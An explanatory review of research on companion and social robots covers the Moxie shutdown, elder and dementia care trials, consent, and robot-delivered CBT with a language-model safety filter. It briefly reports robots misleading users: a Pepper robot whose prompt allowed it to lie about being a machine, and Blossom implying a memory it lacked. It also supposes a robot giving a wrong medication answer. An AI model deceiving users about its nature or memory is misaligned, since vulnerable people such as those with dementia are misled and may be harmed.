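Appearance might matter too. Banerjee, Gonzalez Jimenez and Zheng (2025), in *Help please!*, asked 306 people online how much support they would expect from one of three robots after moving abroad to study. Expected support rose as a robot seemed more humanlike, but only up to a point. Kirk and colleagues found a similar limit for a chatbot's warmth. But Banerjee and colleagues' participants only imagined living with the robot, so their answers are weak evidence about attachment.

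The trial participants were adults who had agreed to use a chatbot on a schedule. Children and isolated older people, for whom companies often design companion robots, may react differently. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes data on those relationships as scarce. The appeal of warmth seems likely to fall with robots too, because this fits what researchers know about novelty. Researchers would need a new trial before applying the estimates of dependency to robots.

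### The end of Moxie

A company can end an owner's relationship with a robot even if the owner wants to continue it. Moxie, a blue robot about a foot tall with large green eyes, was meant to help children aged five to ten practise social skills such as taking turns and managing their emotions. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* says that it ran on a language model in the cloud and quotes a description of how it moved its arms, eyebrows and mouth as it replied. Moxie therefore combined open conversation with a body and a moving face.

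In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of the Moxie robot, announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn. Axios reported in *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) that the $799 robots would probably stop working within days. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied told parents that no feature would work without its servers, that it could not offer refunds and that its terms allowed it to end the service without notice. The company also provided a letter to help parents explain the news to their children.

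Families posted videos of crying children. Longreads (2026), introducing an article from MIT Technology Review, quotes a parent who wrote, "My autistic child is devastated". The videos show that some children were deeply upset, but not how long this lasted. They also don't show how common it was, because children who weren't upset were unlikely to appear on TikTok.

Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* reports that parents suggested paying much higher subscriptions, making the software public or buying the company. Embodied had said that nobody could run Moxie without the cloud, but it later released OpenMoxie, software that let families run the robot from a home computer. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* said the servers would close by 30 January. It offered no technical support and referred parents to a Reddit forum instead. Yang and colleagues argue that OpenMoxie was too technically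 difficult for most families to use.

The risk was already known from *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest article in IEEE Spectrum about how three leading home robots or their makers failed in less than a year. Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed Embodied's announcements and the public reaction online. They conclude that companies design a robot's introduction carefully but neglect its ending, and that in this case parents had to deal with the technical problems and the grief. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, similarly report that no chatbot platform has deliberately designed an ending for its companions.

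The way a robot switches off affects how people feel about it. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had people turn off a robot arm after a task. When all its motors stopped at once, most people said it had died. When it slowly folded inward, most said it had gone to sleep, and they rated it as more likeable and intelligent. A gentle shutdown could spare a child some distress, but making it look like sleep would be misleading if the robot will never be turned on again.

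Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children and asked who was responsible. People most often blamed the company, but many also gave parents, developers or the government some responsibility. They were almost evenly divided over whether the service should have to continue. Supporters wanted basic functions that worked offline, while opponents pointed out that a bankrupt company can't pay for servers. Offline functions would solve part of that problem, because the company wouldn't have to keep paying for them. The sample was small, and the researchers chose clips that showed distress, so the answers don't represent public opinion or the views of the affected families.

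### Is the comfort a deception?

Some of the people Yang and colleagues surveyed objected to the friendship itself, not just to how it ended. Philosophers have made a similar objection for two decades. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow set it out in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), an article about robots in aged care. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot companion comforts people because they believe, at least while they are with it, that it cares about them.
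2. The belief is false, because the robot doesn't care about anyone.
3. People want to be cared for, and falsely believing that someone cares about them does not satisfy that desire.

If this is right, a person can feel better without getting what they wanted from a companion, and anyone who encourages the false belief wrongs them. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey add in *Granny and the Robots* (2012) that treating older people this way can be infantilising. They also worry that a robot could reduce the time others spend with an older person, though they accept that carefully introduced robots can bring benefits. In *Alone Together* (2011), the sociologist Sherry Turkle fears more broadly that people who get used to companions that make no demands may come to expect less from each other.

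One reply is that people can enjoy a robot's company without believing that it cares. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer's comparison of robots with puppets supports this, and so do Kirk and colleagues' results. After a month, most participants still did not believe that AI was conscious, and on average they saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but many were sad to lose it.

But a month with a warm version moved participants about 5 points out of 100 closer to believing that AI is conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. So someone who starts out sure that a companion is only a machine may become less sure over time, and young children and people with dementia may not be sure to begin with. The reply also fails if the robot lies about what it is, as Pinto-Bernal and colleagues' prompt allowed their Pepper robot to do.

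Another reply is that a human friend would be better, but for someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, the alternative to a robot may be the television. The Sparrows would answer that this treats a shortage of human care as unavoidable, when families and governments could provide more, and that a cheap robot gives them a reason not to.

The chatbot trials can't settle this disagreement, because they compared a companion with word games, other chatbots or a different topic of conversation. Loneliness trials with older people come closer, but they would also need to record visits and phone calls before and after the robot arrives. If relatives call less often because of the robot, a comparison with the company the person had before will overstate the robot's benefit.

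## Robots in the care of older people

Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether a robot helps older people, because chance decides who gets the robot, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In the trials so far, the robots either didn't talk or used words supplied by human operators or preset software. Studies of robots with language models have used weaker designs, so the best evidence hardly covers the newest robots.

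### A robot that speaks for human operators

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase recruited people aged 65 or over in and around Tokyo who lived alone, felt lonely and had no cognitive or physical impairment. Sixty-eight people, 64 of them women, completed the trial. Their average age was 82. Half had BOCCO emo, a small tabletop robot with a fixed face, at home for four weeks. The other half received nothing until the trial was over.

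When someone spoke to the robot, it sent the voice message to a trained human operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read out. Operators worked in shifts, day and night. The robot also delivered preset quizzes and reminders, and relatives could send messages through it from a smartphone. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day with the robot.

Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and by 0.6 points in the comparison group, on a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. The difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) equals about three of a person's 20 answers moving by one step, for example from "sometimes" to "rarely". The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, so the benefit was less than half of what they had considered meaningful. Well-being improved by 1.9 points more in the robot group than in the comparison group,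 on a 25-point scale, but depression did not change significantly.

The trial also examined the worry that a robot will replace human company. Participants reported how often they met or phoned friends and relatives, and the number of contacts hardly changed in either group (from 36.6 to 36.8 a month with the robot, and from 37.3 to 37.4 without it). This is reassuring, but the margin of error was nearly eight contacts a month in either direction, and relatives might take longer than a month to get out of the habit of calling.

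Murayama and Takase expect their result to apply to other social robots, because people have described similar experiences with fully automated ones. This is doubtful, since participants said the conversations felt authentic because people, not an AI, had written the replies. The trial tested something close to a messaging service, with a robot in place of the telephone. Lonely people may well feel better when someone answers them at any hour, but the trial can't show whether a language model's replies would have the same effect.

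SECOM, which helped provide the operator service, funded the trial but had no part in the analysis. Its staff delivered and collected the questionnaires. Participants knew whether they had a robot, and after a month of kind attention, some of those who had one may have wanted to report that it had helped.

A follow-up, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026), combined the robot group with people from the comparison group who had the robot afterwards, 67 people in all. Loneliness fell more in people who had less contact with others beforehand, by about 2.1 points more for each step down a three-step scale of contact. With the robot dinosaur Pleo, by contrast, acceptance had fallen most among people with little social support. A robot that passes on replies from a person may suit isolated people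 better than a robot pet, but the follow-up can't establish this because everyone in it had the robot. Murayama and Takase present their finding only as a hypothesis for future trials.

In the follow-up, the researchers report that, after adjustment for other characteristics, loneliness fell by 3.2 points less in people who got the robot first than in those who got it second. This is hard to explain, because the averages in the two papers imply that it fell by 3.7 points in the first group and only about 1.5 in the second. Adjustment rarely reverses a difference so completely when people are assigned to groups at random, so the rest of the analysis should also be read with caution.

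### A robot parrot in dementia day care

PIO is a Korean robot parrot with a built-in tablet and seven facial expressions. It runs preset exercises, not a language model. Lim and Oh (2025), in *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, tested it at two day-care centres with people who had mild to moderate dementia. One group attended twelve 50-minute sessions over six weeks, while the other continued with its usual care. Four people dropped out of each group, leaving 33 in each.

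The sessions followed a story in which the parrot hatched and grew up. Participants shook its egg, fed it, made its clothes, taught it words and colours, exercised with it and took it shopping. They worked in groups of fewer than ten, each with their own robot, and a researcher and two assistants ran the programme.

| Average score | PIO group, before | PIO group, after | Usual care, before | Usual care, after |
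|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive test (0 to 30, higher is better) | 18.1 | 21.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Depression (0 to 15, lower is better) | 5.9 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Cognitive scores rose by 3.9 points in the PIO group and by 0.1 in the other group (p < 0.001). The change in depression did not differ significantly between the groups. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a systematic review, mentions another study of a parrot robot with the same hatching story, in which people who used the robot were less lonely afterwards than a comparison group.

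Scores on most parts of the cognitive test did not improve significantly more with PIO than without it. Only language and knowing the date did, and the sessions had practised language directly. Recall improved by 0.5 points with PIO and 0.3 without it, so there is little sign that people's memory got better. Lim and Oh last tested participants at the end of the six-week programme, so the trial doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

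The assistants who gave the tests did not know which group each person was in, which is a strength of the trial. Participants almost certainly knew whether they were raising a robot parrot, though Lim and Oh call the trial double-blind and say that participants did not know their group.

### Why usual care is a weak comparison

The PIO group received ten hours of exercise, art, music and company that the other group did not. A comparison with usual care measures all of this together:

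measured difference = effect of the robot + effect of the added attention and activities + effect of expecting to benefit

The trial does not show how much of the 3.9 points was due to the robot itself. If the same staff had run the same sessions with a glove puppet and an ordinary tablet, and scores had risen by 3 points, the robot would account for less than 1 point. If scores had not risen at all, the robot would account for nearly all of the 3.9 points. Similarly, the Japanese trial needed a comparison group that could leave messages for the same operators by telephone.

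Usual care is still a fair comparison for a manager deciding whether to buy the whole programme. If the sessions work, the manager may not care which part is responsible, unless a puppet could do the same for less money.

PARO is a furry robot seal that moves and makes animal sounds when people stroke it, but it doesn't speak. In a trial that Wendy Moyle and colleagues published in 2017, 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes had sessions with PARO, sessions with the same seal switched off, or usual care. PARO did better than usual care on some measures of mood and agitation. It did better than the switched-off seal only at engaging people, so much of the comfort apparently came from having something soft to hold.

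Earlier trials had also found that animal robots could reduce loneliness. Murayama and Takase based their 7-point target on a trial of PARO, a robot seal, in a rest home and hospital, and they cite another that reported less loneliness among care-home residents with the robot dog AIBO. They also cite a care-home trial of Pepper, a humanoid that can talk, which found no significant change in loneliness. The trials differed too much to establish that a robot seal reduces loneliness more than a talking humanoid. But the results with animal robots show that a robot can comfort people without speech or a human face, so a benefit from a newer robot isn't necessarily due to its language model.

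### Studies without random assignment

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a study in which 30 older people living alone had an AI care robot for two months and 30 others did not. Loneliness, social isolation and depression improved more in the robot group. The review doesn't describe the assignment as random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

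Fifteen single older people in Singapore became happier and less lonely over repeated meetings with LOVOT, a soft robot on wheels that makes sounds but doesn't talk. That study had no comparison group. Researchers sorted users of Hyodol, a Korean robot doll, into three types by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression scores fell in some types, but the changes were not statistically significant.

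Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, reviewed 17 studies of older people without cognitive impairment who used robots, voice assistants, chatbots or on-screen characters. Only one of the 17 used a language model. None had assessors who were unaware of who had received the technology. There were so few usable comparison groups that the researchers pooled the changes within the groups that had used it:

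effect = average change in the group ÷ standard deviation of the changes

For loneliness, the pooled effect was 0.35, a small to moderate improvement. But people's scores can improve without any technology, especially if researchers recruit them when they feel lonely. Calculated with the same formula, the effect in the Japanese trial was 0.59 in the group with the robot and 0.13 in the group without one. Without a comparison group, researchers would attribute all of the 0.59 to the robot.

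The pooled effect was larger for robots (0.48, from four studies) than for other technology (0.27, from six). However, the confidence interval for robots ran from 0.02 to 0.94, so this difference is very weak evidence that having a body helps.

### A language model in a Paris hospital

Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues in Paris added a language model to a robot partway through the study they report in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (2025). The robot, ARI, is a 1.65-metre humanoid on wheels with arms, a touchscreen and animated eyes. Patients at a geriatric day hospital asked it whatever they liked about the hospital, their appointments or entertainment. From May to July 2023, the robot combined rules, stored answers and basic text generation. From September to December, it used Vicuna, an open language model with 13 billion parameters.

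| | Before the language model | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 18 |
| Exchanges | 36 | 94 |
| Exchanges without an error | 27.8% | 70.2% |
| Robot failed to understand | 47.2% | 17.0% |
| Reply broke off unfinished | 0% | 14.9% |
| Successful exchanges | 25.0% | 74.5% |
| Acceptability (6 to 30) | 12.8 | 20.8 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 40.0 | 60.4 |

This is a big improvement for the patients, who had failed to get a suitable answer three times out of four before the change. The language model probably caused much of it, because such models understand varied wording well. But the team also improved the display of the robot's transcript and made its vision software more efficient. Different patients took part in each period, and they may have asked different questions. The statistical tests treated the 130 exchanges as independent, although they came from only 28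 people, so one person with a clear voice could contribute many successes.

The selection of participants also favoured the robot. The team recruited 41 people but analysed only those who completed a session and appeared in usable video. Some of those excluded had refused to engage with the robot, or it had malfunctioned during their sessions.

Two researchers scored the patients' engagement from video and found no significant change in speech, posture or emotion. This is not very surprising, because the average exchange lasted only 52 seconds and someone asking where the toilet is has little reason to show pleasure. People who talked more also tended to find the robot less acceptable, perhaps because they were trying to repair misunderstandings. The number of words spoken would therefore have been a misleading measure of success.

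*Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) reports a third round of tests, in spring 2024, and includes relatives and friends as well as patients. It probably shares participants with the smaller study, because both used the same robot in the same hospital and its first two rounds took place in the same months. Across the three rounds, 97 people completed the larger study.

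| Average score | Round 1 (14 people) | Round 2 (43 people) | Round 3 (40 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability (6 to 30) | 15.4 | 20.9 | 22.5 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 47.9 | 57.4 | 69.3 |

Acceptability rose significantly when the robot gained a language model in round 2. Usability rose significantly only between rounds 2 and 3, when the robot kept the same model. By round 3, the team had rewritten the prompt, improved the speech recognition, made the robot's head follow people and made the screen show when a conversation began and ended. These changes may have improved usability as much as the model did, but round 1 had only 14 participants, so the study could easily have missed an improvement between rounds 1 and 2.

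Even in round 3, the scores were below the levels the researchers considered necessary for a marketable product (25.81 for acceptability and 72 for usability). One relative in round 2 said that "a good signpost could do it too". Another, in round 3, complained that the robot answered every question by sending people to reception.

### Language-model companions at home

*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) describes a study of a companion robot with a language model. In London, 17 older people tried the robot in focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia, used it at home for a week. The study aimed to find out whether people would accept the robot, not whether it reduced loneliness, and it had no comparison group.

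Participants saw the value of such a robot for lonely people and felt its social presence. They also found the conversation shallow and complained about slow replies and turn-taking, as users of many other robots have. They wanted to control the robot themselves, and they worried about privacy and about machines replacing human contact. The one-week trial was too short to show whether people would keep talking to the robot over the long term.

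Zhang and Qin describe a later study in which the same research group refined a robot that used GPT-4o. It answered faster, and people found it easier to use and more natural to talk to, but their ratings of it as a companion changed little. Smoother conversation is easier to achieve than companionship, so a study that measures only conversation will overstate how fast robots are improving.

ElliQ, a tabletop device that Intuition Robotics designed for older people who live alone, has reached many more homes. It has a lamp-like head that swivels and lights up, but no face. It starts conversations several times a day, suggests activities and gives health reminders. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had received the robot through health and ageing programmes. Of the 173 who answered, 80% agreed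 that they felt less lonely with it, 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people.

The company supplied these data, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024) quotes the lead author, Elizabeth Broadbent, as saying that the study was "primarily run by the company itself". The article also mentions randomised controls, but the paper reports no control group, and Broadbent calls a randomised trial the next step.

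ElliQ itself presented the survey, which may have inflated the scores, since Nass's early experiments suggested that people are polite to a machine that asks about its own performance. Of the 278 people offered the survey, 105 didn't answer, and they had used the robot on fewer days than those who did. If none of those 105 felt less lonely, the share of all 278 who did would be about 50%, compared with 80% of those who answered.

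Broadbent and colleagues also repeat the New York State Office for the Aging's claim of a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users. They don't say whether loneliness fell by 95% or whether 95% of users reported some reduction, which would be a much weaker result.

The survey is also poor evidence about language models. Intuition Robotics announced that it had added generative AI to ElliQ in January 2024, two months before the paper appeared, so the answers almost certainly concern earlier software. The survey does show that many people will live with a faceless talking robot for months, since respondents had been registered for more than nine months on average. However, *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which people found ElliQ's unprompted talk intrusive, rude or patronising.

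### Three devices for people with dementia

*Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* (Lima, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) compared a smart speaker, an animated face on a tablet and a small robot called Miko, which has animated eyes and a mouth. Eleven people with mild to moderate dementia in Chennai talked to each device for four or five minutes. The researchers discuss adding language models as a future step.

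| Average or median | Smart speaker | Face on a tablet | Miko robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Share of time showing positive emotion | 73.9% | 43.0% | 68.9% |
| Difficulty of the interaction (1 to 5) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and with 11 people only a very large one could have been. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because everyone used the devices in the same order, first the speaker, then the face, then the robot. Most participants had never heard of voice assistants, so the speaker may have benefited from being the first machine that ever talked to them. By the time they reached Miko, they had practised talking to machines but may also have been tired. Varying the order would have roughly cancelled out these effects.

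The conversations also differed. The speaker and the face asked people about their health, while people asked Miko questions from a list and could add their own. Someone may smile more when asking a robot about the sights of Chennai than when discussing their blood pressure with a tablet, regardless of how either device looks.

The practical observations are more useful. People had to say Miko's name before every question, and many forgot, so the robot didn't respond. This made Miko, the most elaborate device, the hardest to use. Some participants saw it as a toy and felt treated like children. The sample was also unusual because participants had to speak English, which in India is more common among men of that generation, and only two of the 11 were women.

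### What these studies measured of trust

Lima and colleagues came closest to measuring over-reliance. They asked people whether they would follow each device's suggestions, and 50% agreed for the speaker, 61% for the face and 65% for Miko. But half of the 22 people who answered were caregivers, who had only watched. Also, people saying they would follow advice in general doesn't show whether they would follow bad advice.

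| Study | Source of the robot's words | Nearest measure of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Murayama and Takase | human operators, preset messages | whether most people can be trusted |
| Lim and Oh | preset programme | none |
| Blavette and colleagues | rules, then a language model | one of six topics in the acceptability score |
| Broadbent and colleagues | the company's own software | how often and how deeply people interact |
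| Lima and colleagues | health questionnaires, Miko's software | agreement that one would follow suggestions |

Broadbent and colleagues suggest classifying trust in ElliQ by the frequency, variety, consistency and depth of people's interactions with it. These are measures of engagement, which can differ from trust. Someone who uses the robot only for medicine reminders may follow its health advice more closely than someone who chats to it all day.

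None of these studies deliberately gave people wrong advice or recorded whether they acted on the robot's mistakes. The Paris researchers counted an exchange as successful if the reply was relevant, coherent and suited to the request. Their error categories covered replies that were missing, off the subject, cut short or lost to a technical fault, but not replies that were clear, relevant and false. If ARI had confidently sent a patient to the wrong floor, the exchange could have counted as a success.

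Some patients blamed themselves when the robot failed. One asked, "Am I speaking loud enough?", and others wondered whether their hearing or their mask was the problem. Other patients joked that the robot must have blocked ears. In the larger Paris study, Blavette and colleagues link the self-blame to automation bias, since people who overestimate a machine may take responsibility for its failures. A person who blames themselves for a misunderstanding has less reason to doubt the robot's next answer.

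### Consent when memory is impaired

To consent to using a robot, a person has to understand roughly what it is, who receives what they say to it, and how to stop using it. Someone with dementia may understand this in the morning and forget it by the afternoon.

Researchers have handled informed consent in different ways. Lim and Oh explained the PIO trial to participants and their guardians and obtained written consent, but did not assess whether participants were capable of giving it. They reasoned that a dementia screening test had shown that participants could express their wishes. But they had used the same test to select people who probably had cognitive impairment, and people can express a wish without understanding what they are agreeing to. Lima and colleagues excluded anyone who could not give informed consent. This protects people, but the results don't cover those with more advanced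 dementia, for whom care homes may want such robots.

Mazuz and Yamazaki (2026), in *Developing an effective care model to empower caregivers*, brought RoBoHoN, a small humanoid that danced and sang in response to fixed commands, to an Israeli day centre for people with cognitive impairment. The manager and a social worker asked people for their consent at the start of the day and again before each session, and told them that refusing would not affect their care. Asking again makes sense when a person may not remember agreeing. But people may find it hard to refuse staff they depend on, so someone also has to notice when a participant turns away or falls silent.

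Consent is harder to secure when a robot lives with someone for months. Broadbent and colleagues relied on ElliQ's privacy policy and terms of service for consent to collect and share users' data. A person with failing memory can't be expected to remember terms they accepted months earlier, and a robot that starts conversations can involve them before they have chosen to take part.

People with dementia may also come to believe that the robot is a person, which makes the objection to deceptive comfort more serious. In a study by Lima and colleagues, a dementia professional feared that people with psychosis might mistake the robot's voice for a real person's. Families could ask the person about this early in the illness. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* describes a survey question that would suit: if you had dementia, how comfortable would you be with your main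 supporter letting you believe that an artificial companion was human? An answer given in advance would be a better guide than a relative's guess, although the person might feel differently once the robot was keeping them company.

### Correcting errors a person may forget

The usual protections against wrong advice depend on memory. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students learned to ignore an unreliable language model only when they saw the correct answers. A person with dementia may forget both the correction and how reliable the robot has been. They may even forget the correction but keep a vague sense that the false statement was true.

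Suppose a woman with a poor memory asks her robot whether she has taken her evening tablet, and it wrongly says no. Someone with a better memory might object, but she doesn't remember taking it, so she takes a second dose. Even if her daughter later explains the mistake, the woman may forget the explanation and trust the robot's answer just as much the next evening.

The correction therefore has to change the robot as well as the person's opinion of it. One precaution is to keep the language model from supplying facts that could cause harm if wrong. BOCCO emo gave medicine reminders from a preset schedule. A robot with a language model could do the same, and refer any question about doses already taken to a pill dispenser's record or a carer. Another precaution is to let a carer find and delete any errors the robot has saved. ARI's on-screen transcript let patients and the researcher in the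 room spot when the robot had misheard, though a person alone at home may not read the screen.

A human helper can catch errors that software misses. In the Israeli day centre, staff sat with the group and responded to what people said, and patients in Paris turned to the researcher when they were confused. But people who live alone, the main market for companion robots, usually have no one with them to notice the robot's mistakes.

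Researchers could test these precautions without putting anyone at risk. A robot could give people the wrong day for a singing group, correct itself an hour later and, the next morning, ask them which day the group meets. Comparing people with and without memory problems would show whether they remembered the correction, and whether it worked best when it came from the robot, a card or a carer.

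## Robots in mental health and autism therapy

A robot used in therapy should leave people better able to cope when it isn't there, whereas a companion robot succeeds if people enjoy having it around. Researchers have tried therapy robots with stressed students, office workers and autistic children. In some of the studies with adults, a language model wrote what the robot said, but the main autism trials tested robots from before such models were in common use.

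### Therapy exercises with a robot, a chatbot or a worksheet

Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice unhelpful thoughts, check them against the evidence and respond differently. Therapists usually set exercises to do between sessions, often on worksheets, but many people don't do them. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, tested whether a robot could help with these exercises.

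The researchers, at the University of Southern California, recruited 42 students, and 38 finished the study. Fourteen did the exercises with a robot, 12 with a text chatbot and 12 on web worksheets. Each day they chose between questioning a negative thought and working out how to cope with a problem. They had to do an exercise every day for eight days, then could do as many or as few as they liked for another seven. Everyone received $150, regardless of how many optional exercises they did.

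The robot, Blossom, had a grey crocheted cover and no moving face. Its head rose and fell slowly while it waited, as if it were breathing, and tilted from side to side while it spoke. GPT-3.5 generated the replies for both the robot and the chatbot. Students in all three groups typed their answers because all seven speech recognisers the researchers tried worked poorly with the students' accents. The results therefore don't reflect the speech recognition errors that affect most talking robots.

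Students answered 45 questions about general distress on the first and last days, and 29 questions about anxiety before and after each session.

| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, day 1 | 67.4 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Distress, day 15 | 58.6 | 51.8 | 46.3 |
| Effect size (d) | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.22 |
| Days on which anxiety fell significantly (out of 8) | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Distress fell significantly with the robot (p = 0.042) and the worksheets (p = 0.002), but not with the chatbot. (The paper does not report the chatbot's last two distress figures, but they follow from its other results.) Kian and colleagues suggest that worksheets demand more thought and so teach more lasting skills, while a conversation calms people at the time. That may be right, but the study had no untreated group. It took place at the end of term, when stress was high, so distress could also have changed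 as students finished their exams.

### Why the robot's results don't show that a body helps

It is tempting to conclude that the robot's body made the difference, since the same language model reduced distress with a robot and not without one. But a significant result in one group and not in another is not a test of the difference between them. Distress fell by 8.8 points with the robot and by about 1.7 with the chatbot. The published figures allow a rough comparison:

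difference in improvement = 8.8 − 1.7 = 7.1 points

95% confidence interval ≈ −8 to 22 points

The robot may have been much better than the chatbot, no better, or somewhat worse. The worksheets' 9-point lead over the robot is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly −3 to 21.

The groups also differed in average anxiety before the first session, with scores of 46.8 in the chatbot group, 59.9 in the worksheet group and 66.4 in the robot group. The difference between the chatbot and robot groups was significant (p = 0.025). If each of the 29 questions scores at least 1 point, as is usual for this questionnaire, the lowest possible score is 29. By the seventh day, half of the chatbot group scored 32 or less before the session began, so their scores had almost no room to fall. High scores also tend to fall towards the average without any treatment, which would have favoured the robot.

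Kian and colleagues think the robot may have made people nervous at first, as some students said in interviews. If so, part of its benefit was relief from anxiety it had caused. But the robot group averaged 60.6 before the session on day 8, when the novelty should have worn off, so these students may have been more anxious in general. The paper doesn't describe the assignment to groups as random, and groups this small can be uneven even with random assignment.

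Counting the days with a significant fall in anxiety is a crude way to compare the groups, and the published figures for single days contain at least one inconsistency. Average anxiety in the chatbot group fell by 2.1 points on the first day, which is outside the reported confidence interval of 2.6 to 9.3. A better analysis in the same paper used all 297 sessions and adjusted for each person's anxiety beforehand. Compared with worksheets, anxiety after a session was 6.3 points lower with the robot and 6.7 points lower with the chatbot, so the robot's body added no benefit on this measure.

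The same analysis found that both conversational versions helped most when people were usually more anxious than average. These are its predictions for anxiety after a session, leaving out a small change from day to day:

| Person's usual anxiety before a session | Worksheets | Robot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points below average | 41.9 | 40.0 | 39.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| 10 points above average | 64.5 | 53.8 | 53.6 |

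Even a clear advantage for the robot could have been due to its voice, since the chatbot used only text. Kian and colleagues suggest adding a chatbot with a voice or a character on a screen.

### When the exercises became optional

In the second week, students used the chatbot on an average of 3.7 days, the robot on 2.1 and the worksheets on 1.1. The differences were not significant (p = 0.1), and they don't suggest that having a robot on the desk keeps people practising. In interviews, though, the robot's users were the most positive about daily sessions, and several said that seeing it reminded them to do the exercises. Some students in all three groups said they had stopped because they wanted time to use what they had learned, so fewer sessions may not mean less benefit.

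Students were also much less critical of the language model's faults when the robot spoke its words. This leniency could lead to over-reliance, since people who forgive a robot's poor answers may question its wrong ones less. However, the difference is only an impression from interviews, and nobody tested how the students responded to bad advice. One of the robot's users expected an AI's view to be "mostly objective", while another felt that something so cute had less authority than a licensed therapist.

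The advice was often generic. One student complained that the robot "always suggested to calm down". The robot kept nothing from one session to the next, but it said things like "Let's talk about this next time", and some students believed it remembered them. A few users of both the robot and the chatbot felt worse after dwelling on their problems. Others reported being helped. One student followed Blossom's suggestion to talk to people who cared about them and raised a long-postponed problem with a best friend.

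### Checking what the language model says

Two clinicians read about a tenth of the students' robot and chatbot transcripts, or roughly 28 of about 280 conversations. They found that the model began each exercise properly and then often moved on to explain an idea or discuss what was holding the student back, much as a therapist might. They relied on their experience instead of a scoring guide, and the paper gives no count of mistakes. If one conversation in 50 had contained a harmful reply, a sample of that size would have included none of those conversations more than half the time.

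The researchers also built a safety filter. Before a reply appeared on the screen, and presumably before Blossom spoke it, the system sent GPT-3.5 a second request with a yes-or-no question about whether the advice was "problematic". The researchers wrote more than 200 examples of bad replies and used them to choose the wording of this request. They don't report what share of the examples the filter caught, how often it flagged harmless replies or how many replies it blocked during the study.

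A safety filter can miss harmful replies or block safe ones, and both errors matter. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly blocks 2% of safe ones. In 10,000 replies, it would stop nine of the ten harmful ones, along with about 200 safe ones. Someone who has just described a painful experience could take the missing reply as indifference.

The researchers made the odd choice of setting the filter's temperature to 2, the highest value OpenAI allows. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, so the filter could approve a reply once and reject the same reply the next time. The filter was also the same model as the one it checked, so the two probably shared some blind spots.

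A filter of this kind checks the robot's advice but doesn't assess the person's condition. If a student mentions suicide, a polite and sensible reply may pass the check even though the student needs help from a human being. Kian and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding anyone with moderately severe or severe depression and showing a helpline number after every session. These precautions were reasonable, but they leave open how the filter would work for the people at greatest risk.

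*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) describes a more demanding check of a chatbot. The study followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year, had clinicians review the automated safeguards, and included tests designed to make the model fail. A talking robot would also need a test of its speech recognition, because its safety filter has to work from a transcript. If the recogniser dropped the "not" from "I'm not safe", neither the filter nor the language model could detect the danger from that sentence.

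### Robot coaches at work

Robots can differ greatly as coaches even when they follow the same script. In a study at a technology consultancy, 26 employees each did four weekly exercises, such as recalling something they were grateful for, with one of two robots. QTrobot is a childlike humanoid about 90 centimetres tall, and Misty is a toy-like robot 36 centimetres tall. Both have faces on screens, and the University of Cambridge says the researchers gave them identical voices, facial expressions and scripts.

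*Robotic Mental Well-being Coaches for the Workplace* (2023) reports that employees felt more connection with Misty than with the humanoid QTrobot, thought better of its personality and found its behaviour more appropriate. The researchers attribute this to people expecting a humanoid to converse like a human, which QTrobot couldn't do. The uncanny valley is an unlikely cause because QTrobot is so obviously a machine. But the robots differed in size as well as human likeness, so a small humanoid might have done as well as Misty. The preference also doesn't show that Misty's users gained more from the exercises.

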